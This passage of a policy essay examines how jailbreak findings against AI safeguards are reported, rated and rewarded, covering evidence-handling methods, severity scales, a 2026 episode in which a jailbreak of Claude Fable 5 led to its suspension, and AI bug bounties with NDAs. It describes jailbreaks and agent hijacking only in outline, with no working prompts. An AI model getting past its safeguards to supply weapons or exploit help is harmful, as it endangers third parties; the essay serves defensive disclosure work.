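Engineers repairing a safeguard mainly need the prompts that got past it. They can usually do without a copy of the model's answer, since they can run the prompts again. The answer matters for judging how serious the failure was, but a few people with the right expertise can make that judgment. The prompts are dangerous too, especially if they work on other developers' models, but they become much less useful to an attacker once every affected developer has blocked them. A correct answer stays dangerous even then, so the case for leaving it out of the report is the strongest.

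Measuring how often a jailbreak works can produce more dangerous material. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, a finder who wants a decent estimate might run it a thousand times and end up with about ten dangerous answers. More samples improve a report on biased outputs, but when the outputs are weapons-related, the finder should probably stop at the first success. She can state how many attempts she made without attaching any of the answers.

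### The precedent of child sexual abuse material

Reporting forms already must handle evidence that nobody should pass on. A finder who answers yes to FLARE-AI's question about child sexual abuse material can't continue with the standard form, which directs her to the authorities instead.

Child-safety organisations told Longpre and colleagues that reporters would describe such cases in different ways. People who chose "harms to children" would not see a warning that appeared only under "sexualization", so the designers put it under several categories. Developers also wanted a final check, where the reporter would confirm that she had attached no such material.

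The child-safety organisations preferred that the reporter send the prompts and images to a body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US or the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, and send FLARE-AI a separate report without them. Some experts wanted to remove or limit free text in that separate report, leaving fixed fields for the model's name and the fact that someone had flagged a risk. FLARE-AI blocks the report instead. This is simpler and probably safer for the reporter, but FLARE-AI's other recipients then don't learn from her that the model has the flaw.

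The design that Longpre and colleagues describe has no equivalent for CBRN content. Suppose a finder gets a chatbot to answer a question about biological weapons. She states on the form that no harm has occurred, that someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and that it does not involve child abuse. The standard form then lets her describe the flaw, enter the steps to reproduce it and upload the conversation. At the end she sees a list of developers, coordinators and databases, some of them already selected. She can deselect them, and FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally by default, which reduces the danger. The design's access controls also give incident databases only public information, while developers receive the full technical details. But a weapons-related report needs tighter limits, since not everyone who handles reports at a developer needs to read it.

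One possible reason for the gap is that the consultation included Thorn, a child-safety organisation, but no organisation that works mainly on chemical or biological weapons.

Copying the block used for child sexual abuse material would not work very well for information about weapons. Established bodies receive child sexual abuse material, and the rule against possessing it is fairly clear. Weapons information ranges from textbook chemistry to material that some countries restrict, and a finder often can't tell where in that range an answer falls. The developer also needs to learn about the failure before it can repair the safeguard.

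The two-track idea is a better starting point. A CBRN branch would have to begin before the first free-text box, so the finder sees the warning before she pastes anything. It should treat "possibly" as a yes. After a yes, it would switch off file uploads, replace the description with fixed choices, and clear the list of recipients. The finder would send the sanitised report to the developer and the evidence, if anyone needed it, through a restricted channel. The report file should carry a label that stops a recipient's software from forwarding or publishing it automatically. FLARE-AI's files already include a label for reports that involve child abuse, and its code is open and modular, so adding another label should not be difficult.

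There are two reasonable objections. A thief could use the label to find the reports worth stealing, so the sanitised version has to be safe even if it leaks. Cautious finders might also choose "possibly" for anything that mentions chemistry, which could overwhelm the few people qualified to review these reports, so the branch would need some way to return ordinary reports to the standard form.

### Proving a finding without spreading it

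The simplest approach is redaction, where the finder blacks out the dangerous parts of the answer and leaves enough to show that the model didn't refuse. A reader can see that the answer is long and looks detailed, but can't tell whether it was correct. Redaction is also easy to get wrong. A finder may hide the quantities but leave an outline that an expert could complete, or cover text in a document without deleting it.

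A harmless stand-in question avoids dangerous answers altogether. The developer chooses a safe subject and sets the model's safeguard to block it as if it were dangerous. Antivirus products are similarly designed to treat the harmless EICAR test file as malware. If a jailbreak gets the model to answer the stand-in question, it has defeated the safeguard, and the finder can send the whole conversation. This works well when the flaw is in a safeguard that treats the stand-in and the real subject alike. If the real subject has extra protection, the test exaggerates the problem. The test also can't be used to measure how much the model knows about weapons.

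Session identifiers are probably the best option for a closed model. A session identifier labels one conversation on the developer's servers, and FLARE-AI has an optional field for it. The finder sends the identifier, and the developer uses it to find the conversation in its own logs, so no new copy of the answer has to leave the company. The developer can also look at the finder's other attempts, including the failures, which makes selective reporting harder for much the same reason that DEF CON's complete records did.

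This method depends on the developer having kept the log. If the finder used another company's product, that company may hold part of the record, and if she ran an open-weight model on her own computer, the developer has no log. The method also requires trust in the developer, because an outside coordinator can't look up the conversation to settle a dispute. Some developers asked Longpre and colleagues for something more convenient than a text box, such as automatic links to sessions. Those links should open only for authorised staff, because a link that worked for anyone who had it would be no safer than an attached transcript.

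If the recipient needs the full evidence, the finder can encrypt it with a public key that belongs to a named person or small team. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a file, but only someone with the matching private key can decrypt it. FLARE-AI's design encrypts all its communications, but this protects a report only while it travels between computers. Anyone with access to a shared inbox could still read the report after it arrives. Encrypting the file for a named recipient prevents this, at least until that person decrypts it and makes a copy. It doesn't protect the finder's own copy or make unlawful possession lawful.

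A hash commitment proves something much narrower. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file changes the string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same string, or work backwards from the string to an unpredictable file. The finder takes her full report *m*, adds a long random number *r*, and publishes only

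*c* = H(*r* ‖ *m*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one item follows the other. If she later shows *r* and *m* to an adjudicator, the adjudicator can recompute *c* and confirm that she had that exact report when she published the string.

The random number matters because reports can be predictable. If a report followed a template with only a million plausible versions, an attacker could hash all of them within seconds and see which one matched. A long random number makes this search infeasible, as long as the finder keeps the number secret.

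A commitment can settle a dispute about who found a flaw first, or about whether the finder changed her story. It can't show that the finding is true or serious, since a hash of nonsense looks like a hash of a real discovery. A dishonest finder could commit to fifty claims and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. If the finding is hazardous, she should never open the commitment in public, because that would publish the report. A commitment is therefore useful alongside a session identifier or an encrypted file, but works poorly as a replacement for either.

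### The same form, filled in twice

The table uses some of FLARE-AI's fields for two imaginary reports about closed models. In one, a chatbot writes worse job references for women than for men. The other concerns an answer that may be relevant to weapons, so its column shows only what the finder gives and what she withholds.

| Field | Biased output | Weapons-relevant output |
|---|---|---|
| Has harm occurred? | No | Given |
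| Could someone with bad intent use it? | No | Given |
| System | Model, version and access through the website | Given |
| Time | Dates of the first and last tests | Given |
| Description | References for women omit technical skills more often | A safeguard failed; subject and answer withheld |
| Impact | Economic harm to job applicants | Broad category only |
| Frequency | 155 of 500 references for women, 75 of 500 for men | Number of attempts; outputs withheld |
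| Steps to reproduce | Every prompt, with only the names changed | Withheld from the form |
| Session identifier | Given | Given to the developer only |
| Evidence files | All 1,000 references | Withheld |
| Potential policy violation | The developer's rule against discrimination | Given |
| Recipients | Developer, databases and other developers | One named contact at the developer |

More detail from the finder improves the biased-output report, and a leak of the file would do little harm. The gap between the two rates, 31% and 15%, is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size, and anyone with the prompts can repeat the test on another model.

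The developer can still act on the weapons-relevant report. The developer's contact retrieves the conversation, passes the prompts to the engineers who maintain the safeguard, and asks an expert to assess the answer. If the log is missing, the contact can ask the finder for an encrypted copy. If the developer ignores or disputes the report, a hash commitment can prove what the finder had written. But an outsider who sees only the form can't tell whether the chatbot repeated a textbook or gave an attacker substantial help.

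## How severe a finding is, and who decides

Before acting on a report, a developer must judge how serious the finding is. A minor jailbreak can wait for the next update, while a severe one may justify an overnight repair, warnings to other developers and a call to the government. In June 2026, a developer and a government disagreed about the severity of a jailbreak, and one of the world's most capable AI models went offline for everyone.

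### Why existing scores fit badly

CVSS fits jailbreaks badly for much the same reason as the CVE definition of a vulnerability does. CVSS mainly rates damage to the flawed system, but a jailbroken chatbot keeps working normally, and any harm is to other people. Two jailbreaks that get past a filter in the same way could receive the same base score even though one produces rude poems and the other produces ransomware.

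CVSS also has no metric for what the attacker could do without the flaw. This hardly matters for a router, because without the flaw the attacker has no way in. For a chatbot it may be the most important question, since the attacker could get much of the same information from textbooks, search engines and other models.

Researchers who test jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that these rates are hard to compare because each group of testers chooses its own hazards, prompts and scoring rules. For example, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, but another group could reasonably require several areas.

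A success rate also doesn't measure how severe the successful attacks are. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading an AI agent by the worst action it took, on a scale from 0 to 6. In its tests, one defence had an attack success rate of zero, yet the agent still took an action outside its permitted scope.

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, has a severity score from 0 to 10. With each quantity running from 0 to 1, the formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* amounts to

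score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.3*S* + 0.3*D*),

where *V* and *M* are the breadth of vendors and models affected, *S* is the range of subjects, and *D* is how dangerous the outputs are. A jailbreak with full marks for breadth and range would therefore score 7 before anyone considered its outputs. The formula has no term for what attackers can already do, and that was the main point in dispute in June.

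### The Fable 5 episode

In April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking for general release. The company was already in a dispute with the Trump administration over military use of its models, and *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that relations worsened as Anthropic widened access to Mythos. It also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before the next release, so the jailbreak was probably not the only reason for what followed.

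On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

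Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and a Glasswing partner, then found a way past some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic.

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. In Herrera and Nolan's account, which comes from two sources familiar with Amazon, the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials scheduled for another subject. The officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. In Axios's account, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic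 AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters story in the Straits Times, also reports that Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

It is also unclear who started the conversation. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's only public comment was that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details, which is consistent with either side having started it. The accounts agree that Amazon told senior officials directly, on the Thursday. That was two days after the release and before Anthropic had a fix, whereas CERT/CC normally gives a vendor 45 days before publishing. Amazon didn't publish anything, but telling the government had a larger effect than most publications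 do.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. Anthropic says a directive from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

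The government has explained itself mostly through anonymous officials. The directive gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls did not immediately answer Reuters. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. The basis for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said officials never raised it.

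Anthropic argued from the start that the finding was minor. Its fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), explains that the technique led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The company's 12 June statement had not mentioned this code. Anthropic ran the same cases on other models, and less capable ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

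Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this result. The best outside support comes from Katie Moussouris, who has designed bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon and who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the directive misguided and describes what the model did as ordinary defensive work. She says Amazon's researchers tested the model on code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws.

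This seems to be decent evidence that the outputs in the report gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a test on known and planted flaws can't show whether the technique would have uncovered a flaw that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capability, but no independent group has published a test of that claim.

Officials also seem to have been judging the danger of the model itself, whereas Anthropic rated what the flaw in the safeguard had let through. One official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. If a model is uniquely dangerous, any flaw in its safeguard looks alarming, regardless of what it has let through so far.

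Talks in Washington had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted a drawback of this kind. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* confirms that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the tighter safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

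Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN worked on Fable 5 at launch, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. This suggests progress, but 11 harmless jailbreaks matter less than one that helps to shut down a hospital. FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in August, showed no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a universal jailbreak has gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists.

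### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. It published a draft shortly after Fable 5 returned, along with an open programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

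The level depends on four scores.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | Available tools give the same help | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
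| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or very easy to find |

Capability gain concerns hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting language models, so a jailbreak could be very hard to use and still give a skilled hacker something valuable. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

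The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Adding makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by a similar factor *k*. Scores of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* then multiply the danger by *k*^(*a*+*b*+*c*+*d*), so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities and harms. Anthropic doesn't give this derivation, but it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit".

A rating of zero on such a scale counts as 1, because *k*⁰ is 1. A jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still score points for being broad, easy and public. Anthropic avoids this with a separate rule that stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0 if the capability gain is zero.

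A grader can raise the computed level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but can't lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very damaging output, such as a previously undiscovered critical flaw in widely used software, or a jailbreak that nobody can block soon. Anthropic plans to use the scale to set its response times. It says it will begin mitigations immediately once it has confirmed a jailbreak of the worst kind, such as one that attackers are using against power grids or banks. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

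In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a simple database attack from common tutorials.

For example, suppose someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging component. When the flaw became public in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have given attackers a large capability gain and been rated severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives attackers no capability gain over existing tools, scoring stops, and it is rated CJS-0.

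Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right. This calls for some caution about the scale, because its main author had just lost its best product for almost three weeks over that finding. The scale could still be sound, and with such a scale, officials who disagreed would at least have had to say which score they disputed.

### Problems with the scale

Log4Shell is a favourable example for a moving baseline because the world had become safer as people patched their systems and scanners could find those still vulnerable. But the baseline also rises when another developer releases a model that gives the same help, which makes nobody safer. Suppose three companies' models can all help with some attack. Each company can truthfully say that a jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because the attacker could use either of the others. All three jailbreaks are then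 rated CJS-0, even though the attacker can still get help.

A developer could use its own older models as the baseline for a new one. Five of the eight models that reproduced Fable 5's exploit demonstration were Anthropic's, although the other three came from competitors. The baseline also affects what Anthropic blocks, since its safeguards target vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As more models become able to find these vulnerabilities, the safeguards have fewer to block.

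There is a good argument against freezing the baseline, though. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) observes that an advanced cyber capability may later become ordinary defensive practice. A baseline from 2021 would eventually lead developers to block routine security work. A developer deciding what to repair first should also consider what its own repair would change. But the same score becomes a problem when a government uses it to judge the combined danger from all models. One solution would be to publish two scores, one against today's tools and one against a fixed date, and to explain whether any difference came from better defences or from more dangerous models.

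The cut-off at zero makes this judgement even more important. A jailbreak keeps all its points for breadth, ease and discoverability if its capability gain is scored as 1, but loses them all if the gain is scored as 0. A grader who wanted a low rating would only have to justify that 0, and the floor rule would not prevent this because it applies after the grader has chosen the scores.

A finder's silence also lowers the score, since a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0 for discoverability. This is sensible as a measure of immediate danger, but Rauch's old objection to secrecy applies: the honest finder may not have been the first. The draft also doesn't settle how to score a technique that is easy to find but that its reporter keeps quiet, which deserves full marks yet can score 0. And if rewards or repair times depend on the level, a finder could get a faster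 response by publishing, which developers should not encourage.

CVSS handles this better by separating the flaw from what attackers are currently doing with it. The CJS scale could do the same, with one score for how hard the technique would be for someone else to find and another for who is known to have it.

Nobody yet knows how often two graders would give the same jailbreak the same severity level. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* includes a similar check of its own scale. A panel of leading AI models closely matched the correct severity ranking but shared a blind spot for attacks that escalated over several steps, which shows that graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. The CJS draft has worked examples but no such check, and it leaves combinations of jailbreaks to the grader's discretion.

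### Would it work for biology?

The CJS scale covers only cyber risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support it and want developers to agree on similar scales for other catastrophic risks. They name BioTIER, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, as a standard that graders could draw on.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 biology questions into three sets. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the questions, which went through three rounds of review. The highest-risk set has 249 questions on a narrow range of topics, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens, and models should refuse to answer them for general users. Another 149 concern research with both good and bad uses, and a developer might let models answer these for verified scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless or close to the boundary, and models should always answer them.

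BioTIER sorts questions by topic rather than by how much an answer would add to what an attacker already has, because that added help is hard to measure in biology. Anthropic could test whether weaker models found the same software flaws by running them on the same code. The equivalent test in biology might need people, a laboratory and months of work, and Marshall and colleagues describe such studies as slow, expensive and ethically constrained. They cite a randomised trial of whether models from mid-2025 helped novices with virology-related laboratory work. It found no statistically significant gain overall, despite signs of help on some tasks. Many participants in both groups failed to finish, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

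If a grader treated that result as zero capability gain, every biology jailbreak of those models would be CJS-0. This would be a serious mistake, because failing to detect a gain does not show that there is none. A biology scale should let a grader stop only when there is good evidence of no gain, and should otherwise use the topic as a rough substitute for measured gain. A correct answer to a question in the highest-risk set would then count as severe until someone showed otherwise.

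Public availability is also a weaker excuse in biology, because no patch can make correct instructions for a weapon useless the way patches did for Log4Shell exploits. Comparing models is riskier too, since asking five models the same dangerous question may produce five dangerous answers.

The breadth axis would also need to change. A cyber jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores 0, but help with a single pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe. Breadth still matters if an attacker needs help with many steps, as Anthropic points out, but it shouldn't lower the score when one step is the main obstacle.

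BioTIER can't determine how severe an individual finding is. It tests whether a model refuses direct questions, while a finder with a jailbreak needs to know whether the model's answer was correct and useful. Results also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, probably because developers keep adjusting their safeguards. But a triage team can judge a question's topic on the day a report arrives, with far less argument than it would have over capability gain.

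### Developers grading their own failures

At present, the developer usually decides how severe a finding is. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which covers jailbreaks of its classifiers, pays on a sliding scale based on an internal rubric, at Anthropic's sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that finders can't see such rubrics, and that a top-severity finding at one company may barely interest another. They also think developers have a reason to understate severity, since companies like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to its findings but contest their severity.

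The main arguments for letting a developer grade the severity of flaws in its own models are speed and access. The developer can test a reported jailbreak on several of its models within hours and search its logs for other people using the same technique. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. The developer can also start a repair without waiting for permission. Grading hazardous evidence internally also means fewer people read it.

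Outsiders have their own interests too. A finder may exaggerate to earn a larger reward, and 0DIN's business depends on jailbreaks being important. Amazon sells cloud services to governments while holding a large stake in Anthropic. The US government was in a dispute with Anthropic when it judged Amazon's finding, and it took only about a day to do so. On the published evidence, Anthropic's rating of the finding was probably closer to the truth than the government's, so the June episode is a poor argument for simply moving the decision elsewhere.

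A developer's severity rating isn't enough by itself, since Anthropic's was of little use when officials didn't believe it. Software vendors also judge reports first, but a finder who thinks a vendor has underrated a bug can eventually publish the details and let everyone check. A hazardous finding can't be published this way, so someone with private access has to check the rating.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply, and let finders appeal severity ratings to an independent expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count these overrides in its published statistics. This seems like a good compromise because the developer can still act on its own rating during the appeal. In the United States, CAISI would be a natural place to appeal the rating of a cyber jailbreak,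 although developers might not see it as independent because it belongs to the department that issued the June directive. For a biological finding, the expert should probably use the developer's own systems to read the evidence.

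## Bug bounties and non-disclosure agreements

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws and sets rules for what they may test and publish. Few AI company bounties cover jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological weapons, but they require finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them from revealing specified information. Many security researchers dislike these contracts because their field spent years moving away from a system in which vendors could keep flaws secret indefinitely. But an NDA is easier to justify for a weapons-related finding than for a router bug.

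### Why most bounties exclude jailbreaks

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, give more detail on the survey of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for each one's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. About 40% of the companies paid for reports, but only 48 had policies that mentioned AI flaws.

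Those 48 mostly wanted flaws that resemble ordinary security bugs. Unauthorised access to data was in scope all nine times a policy mentioned it, jailbreaks three times out of 11, and harmful outputs 10 times out of 22. Companies usually excluded a flaw because it had no demonstrable impact, was expected model behaviour, or could not be reproduced reliably. Google also argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

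The argument about sessions works when a user tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when a user gets help with a weapon, because the victims would be people who had never used the chatbot.

The survey is a limited guide to what companies do. Piao and colleagues read public documents, including policy changes up to August 2025, and could not see the rules of ten private programmes. A company may also accept a jailbreak report that its policy doesn't mention. But a finder has to use the same public documents to decide where to send a report, so she faces the confusion that Piao and colleagues describe.

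Google has explained its position more fully than most companies. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the program Google launched in October 2025, which gives its top reward for attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products. The program excludes jailbreaks because Google thinks a bounty is the wrong format for problems with a model's content, which it asks people to report through the product itself. An earlier version of the rules (Google, 2023) already excluded harmful answers that anyone could find online.

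Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a further reason from Google, that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims could be true, since a developer can often block a known technique quickly and still be years away from a model that resists new ones. That difficulty is a good reason for Google not to promise a permanent fix, but it doesn't explain why Google shouldn't want to hear about the known technique.

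They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement. A separate form for unlawful content comes with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither tool has a place to describe the jailbreak, so Google could learn from a thumbs-down that one answer was bad, but not that the same method would work on many other questions.

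OpenAI has two public bounties. Its Security Bug Bounty covers ordinary vulnerabilities, and in March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for AI-specific problems. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*, the new programme covers hijacking agents through text, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and bypasses of account restrictions. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI therefore avoids investigating flukes, but the rule also excludes an attack that works one time in three, which could hijack many agents if an attacker placed the text in front of thousands of them.

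Jailbreaks are out of scope for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty too. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI gave rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results it would not reward. The magazine also reports that OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm. For biological risks, OpenAI sends researchers to a separate private programme.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

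OpenAI has run these bounties since July 2025, and the basic test has stayed the same. It sets a fixed list of questions about biological risks, and the participant has to find one prompt that gets the model to answer every question, starting each time from a new conversation. This tests for a universal jailbreak, because a trick that depends on the wording of one question will fail on the others.

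The first round, announced in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), covered ChatGPT agent and had ten questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to clear all ten with one prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms for GPT‑5 in September, but also required that the prompt not trigger OpenAI's moderation. In both rounds, OpenAI chose the participants from its list of trusted testers and from applicants, and the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

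OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April with five questions instead of ten. If a prompt has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it will work on all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) and on all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The new test was easier if its questions were as hard as the old ones, but people outside the programme can't check whether they were. The terms no longer listed a fixed prize for using several prompts, though OpenAI could still pay smaller amounts for partial success.

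In July 2026 the bounty became a permanent programme with rolling applications. OpenAI (2026) raised the top reward to $50,000 and limited the programme to GPT-5.6 from 28 July. It will announce later changes of scope to participants. New participants still sign an NDA. The July announcement doesn't repeat what the NDA covers, but nothing in it suggests that OpenAI has relaxed the April terms.

A prompt that succeeds on four questions out of five would be only a partial success in this programme, yet it might give an attacker everything they wanted. The bounty is therefore a good way to find broad failures of a safeguard but not narrow ones, which it finds poorly. The programme also seems to have dropped chemistry, since the 2025 rounds covered chemistry and biology and the 2026 terms mention only biology.

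None of OpenAI's four announcements gives the number of participants, the amount paid out, or any repair that resulted. OpenAI also doesn't explain why it raised the reward. Nobody may have won the old one, or OpenAI may have wanted more applicants. Results for ordinary bugs are easier to find. OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, and Google had paid over $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025. An attacker would learn very little from similar totals for jailbreaks, so the danger of the subject is not a good reason to withhold them.

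### Anthropic's closed and open programmes

Anthropic's closed programme is similar to OpenAI's. Under rules dated March 2026, Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Accepted participants receive the questions and free access to a copy of the latest model with its classifiers. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

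After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic announced the open programme together with the draft severity scale. The programme covers cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and does not pay for reports. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without an NDA, finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other affected developers.

The table shows the most recent terms of each programme.

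| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Entry | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty, July 2026 | One prompt that clears a fixed set of biology questions | $50,000 | Vetted applicants | NDA, which in earlier rounds covered all findings |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account rules | Paid, no maximum reported | Open | No NDA reported |
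| Anthropic closed programme, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks on a set of biology questions | $35,000 | Vetted applicants | NDA, even after a fix |
| Anthropic open programme, July 2026 | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Open | Finder and Anthropic agree the timing |
| Google AI bounty, October 2025 | Attacks on users' accounts and data, theft of model weights | $20,000 | Open | Google asks for advance notice |

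Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the two vetted programmes CBRN bounties, but the programmes' current terms cover only biology. A finder whose jailbreak gets a model to help with a chemical or nuclear weapon doesn't clearly qualify for any programme in the table, unless the same method also works on the biology questions.

### The case for an NDA

According to the Anthropic rules, the NDA protects the programme's confidentiality, but this doesn't explain why the programme needs to be confidential. The best argument for confidentiality starts from the fact that a correct answer remains dangerous. If the NDA expired after 90 days, the finder could then publish the answer while it was still dangerous.

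Fixes also take time, partly because the developer has to check that a change to the safeguard doesn't block too many harmless requests. Anyone who learns the prompt in the meantime can use it to collect dangerous answers.

Finally, developers need enforceable terms as well as vetting. A biology bounty gives each participant a list of questions that the developer considers dangerous, and the list could show an attacker what to pursue. Background checks help the developer choose trustworthy people, but a contract gives it a legal remedy if a participant discloses the questions. The contract also protects the test, because the developer would have to write new questions if the old ones became public.

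These are good reasons for some kind of NDA, but they justify different restrictions. The danger of the answers justifies keeping them secret indefinitely. The time needed for a fix justifies keeping the method secret until the fix is ready, and perhaps longer, since a blocked prompt may work again after small changes. The need to enforce the rules justifies having a contract, but doesn't determine how much it should cover. None of these reasons justifies stopping a participant from saying, a year after the fix, that she got past the safeguard and that the developer took three weeks to respond.

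A developer may also want confidentiality because participants sometimes test unreleased systems. Anthropic, for example, occasionally asks them to try classifiers it hopes to launch later. It has a commercial interest in keeping those confidential, though that interest mostly ends at launch.

### Criticism of the current terms

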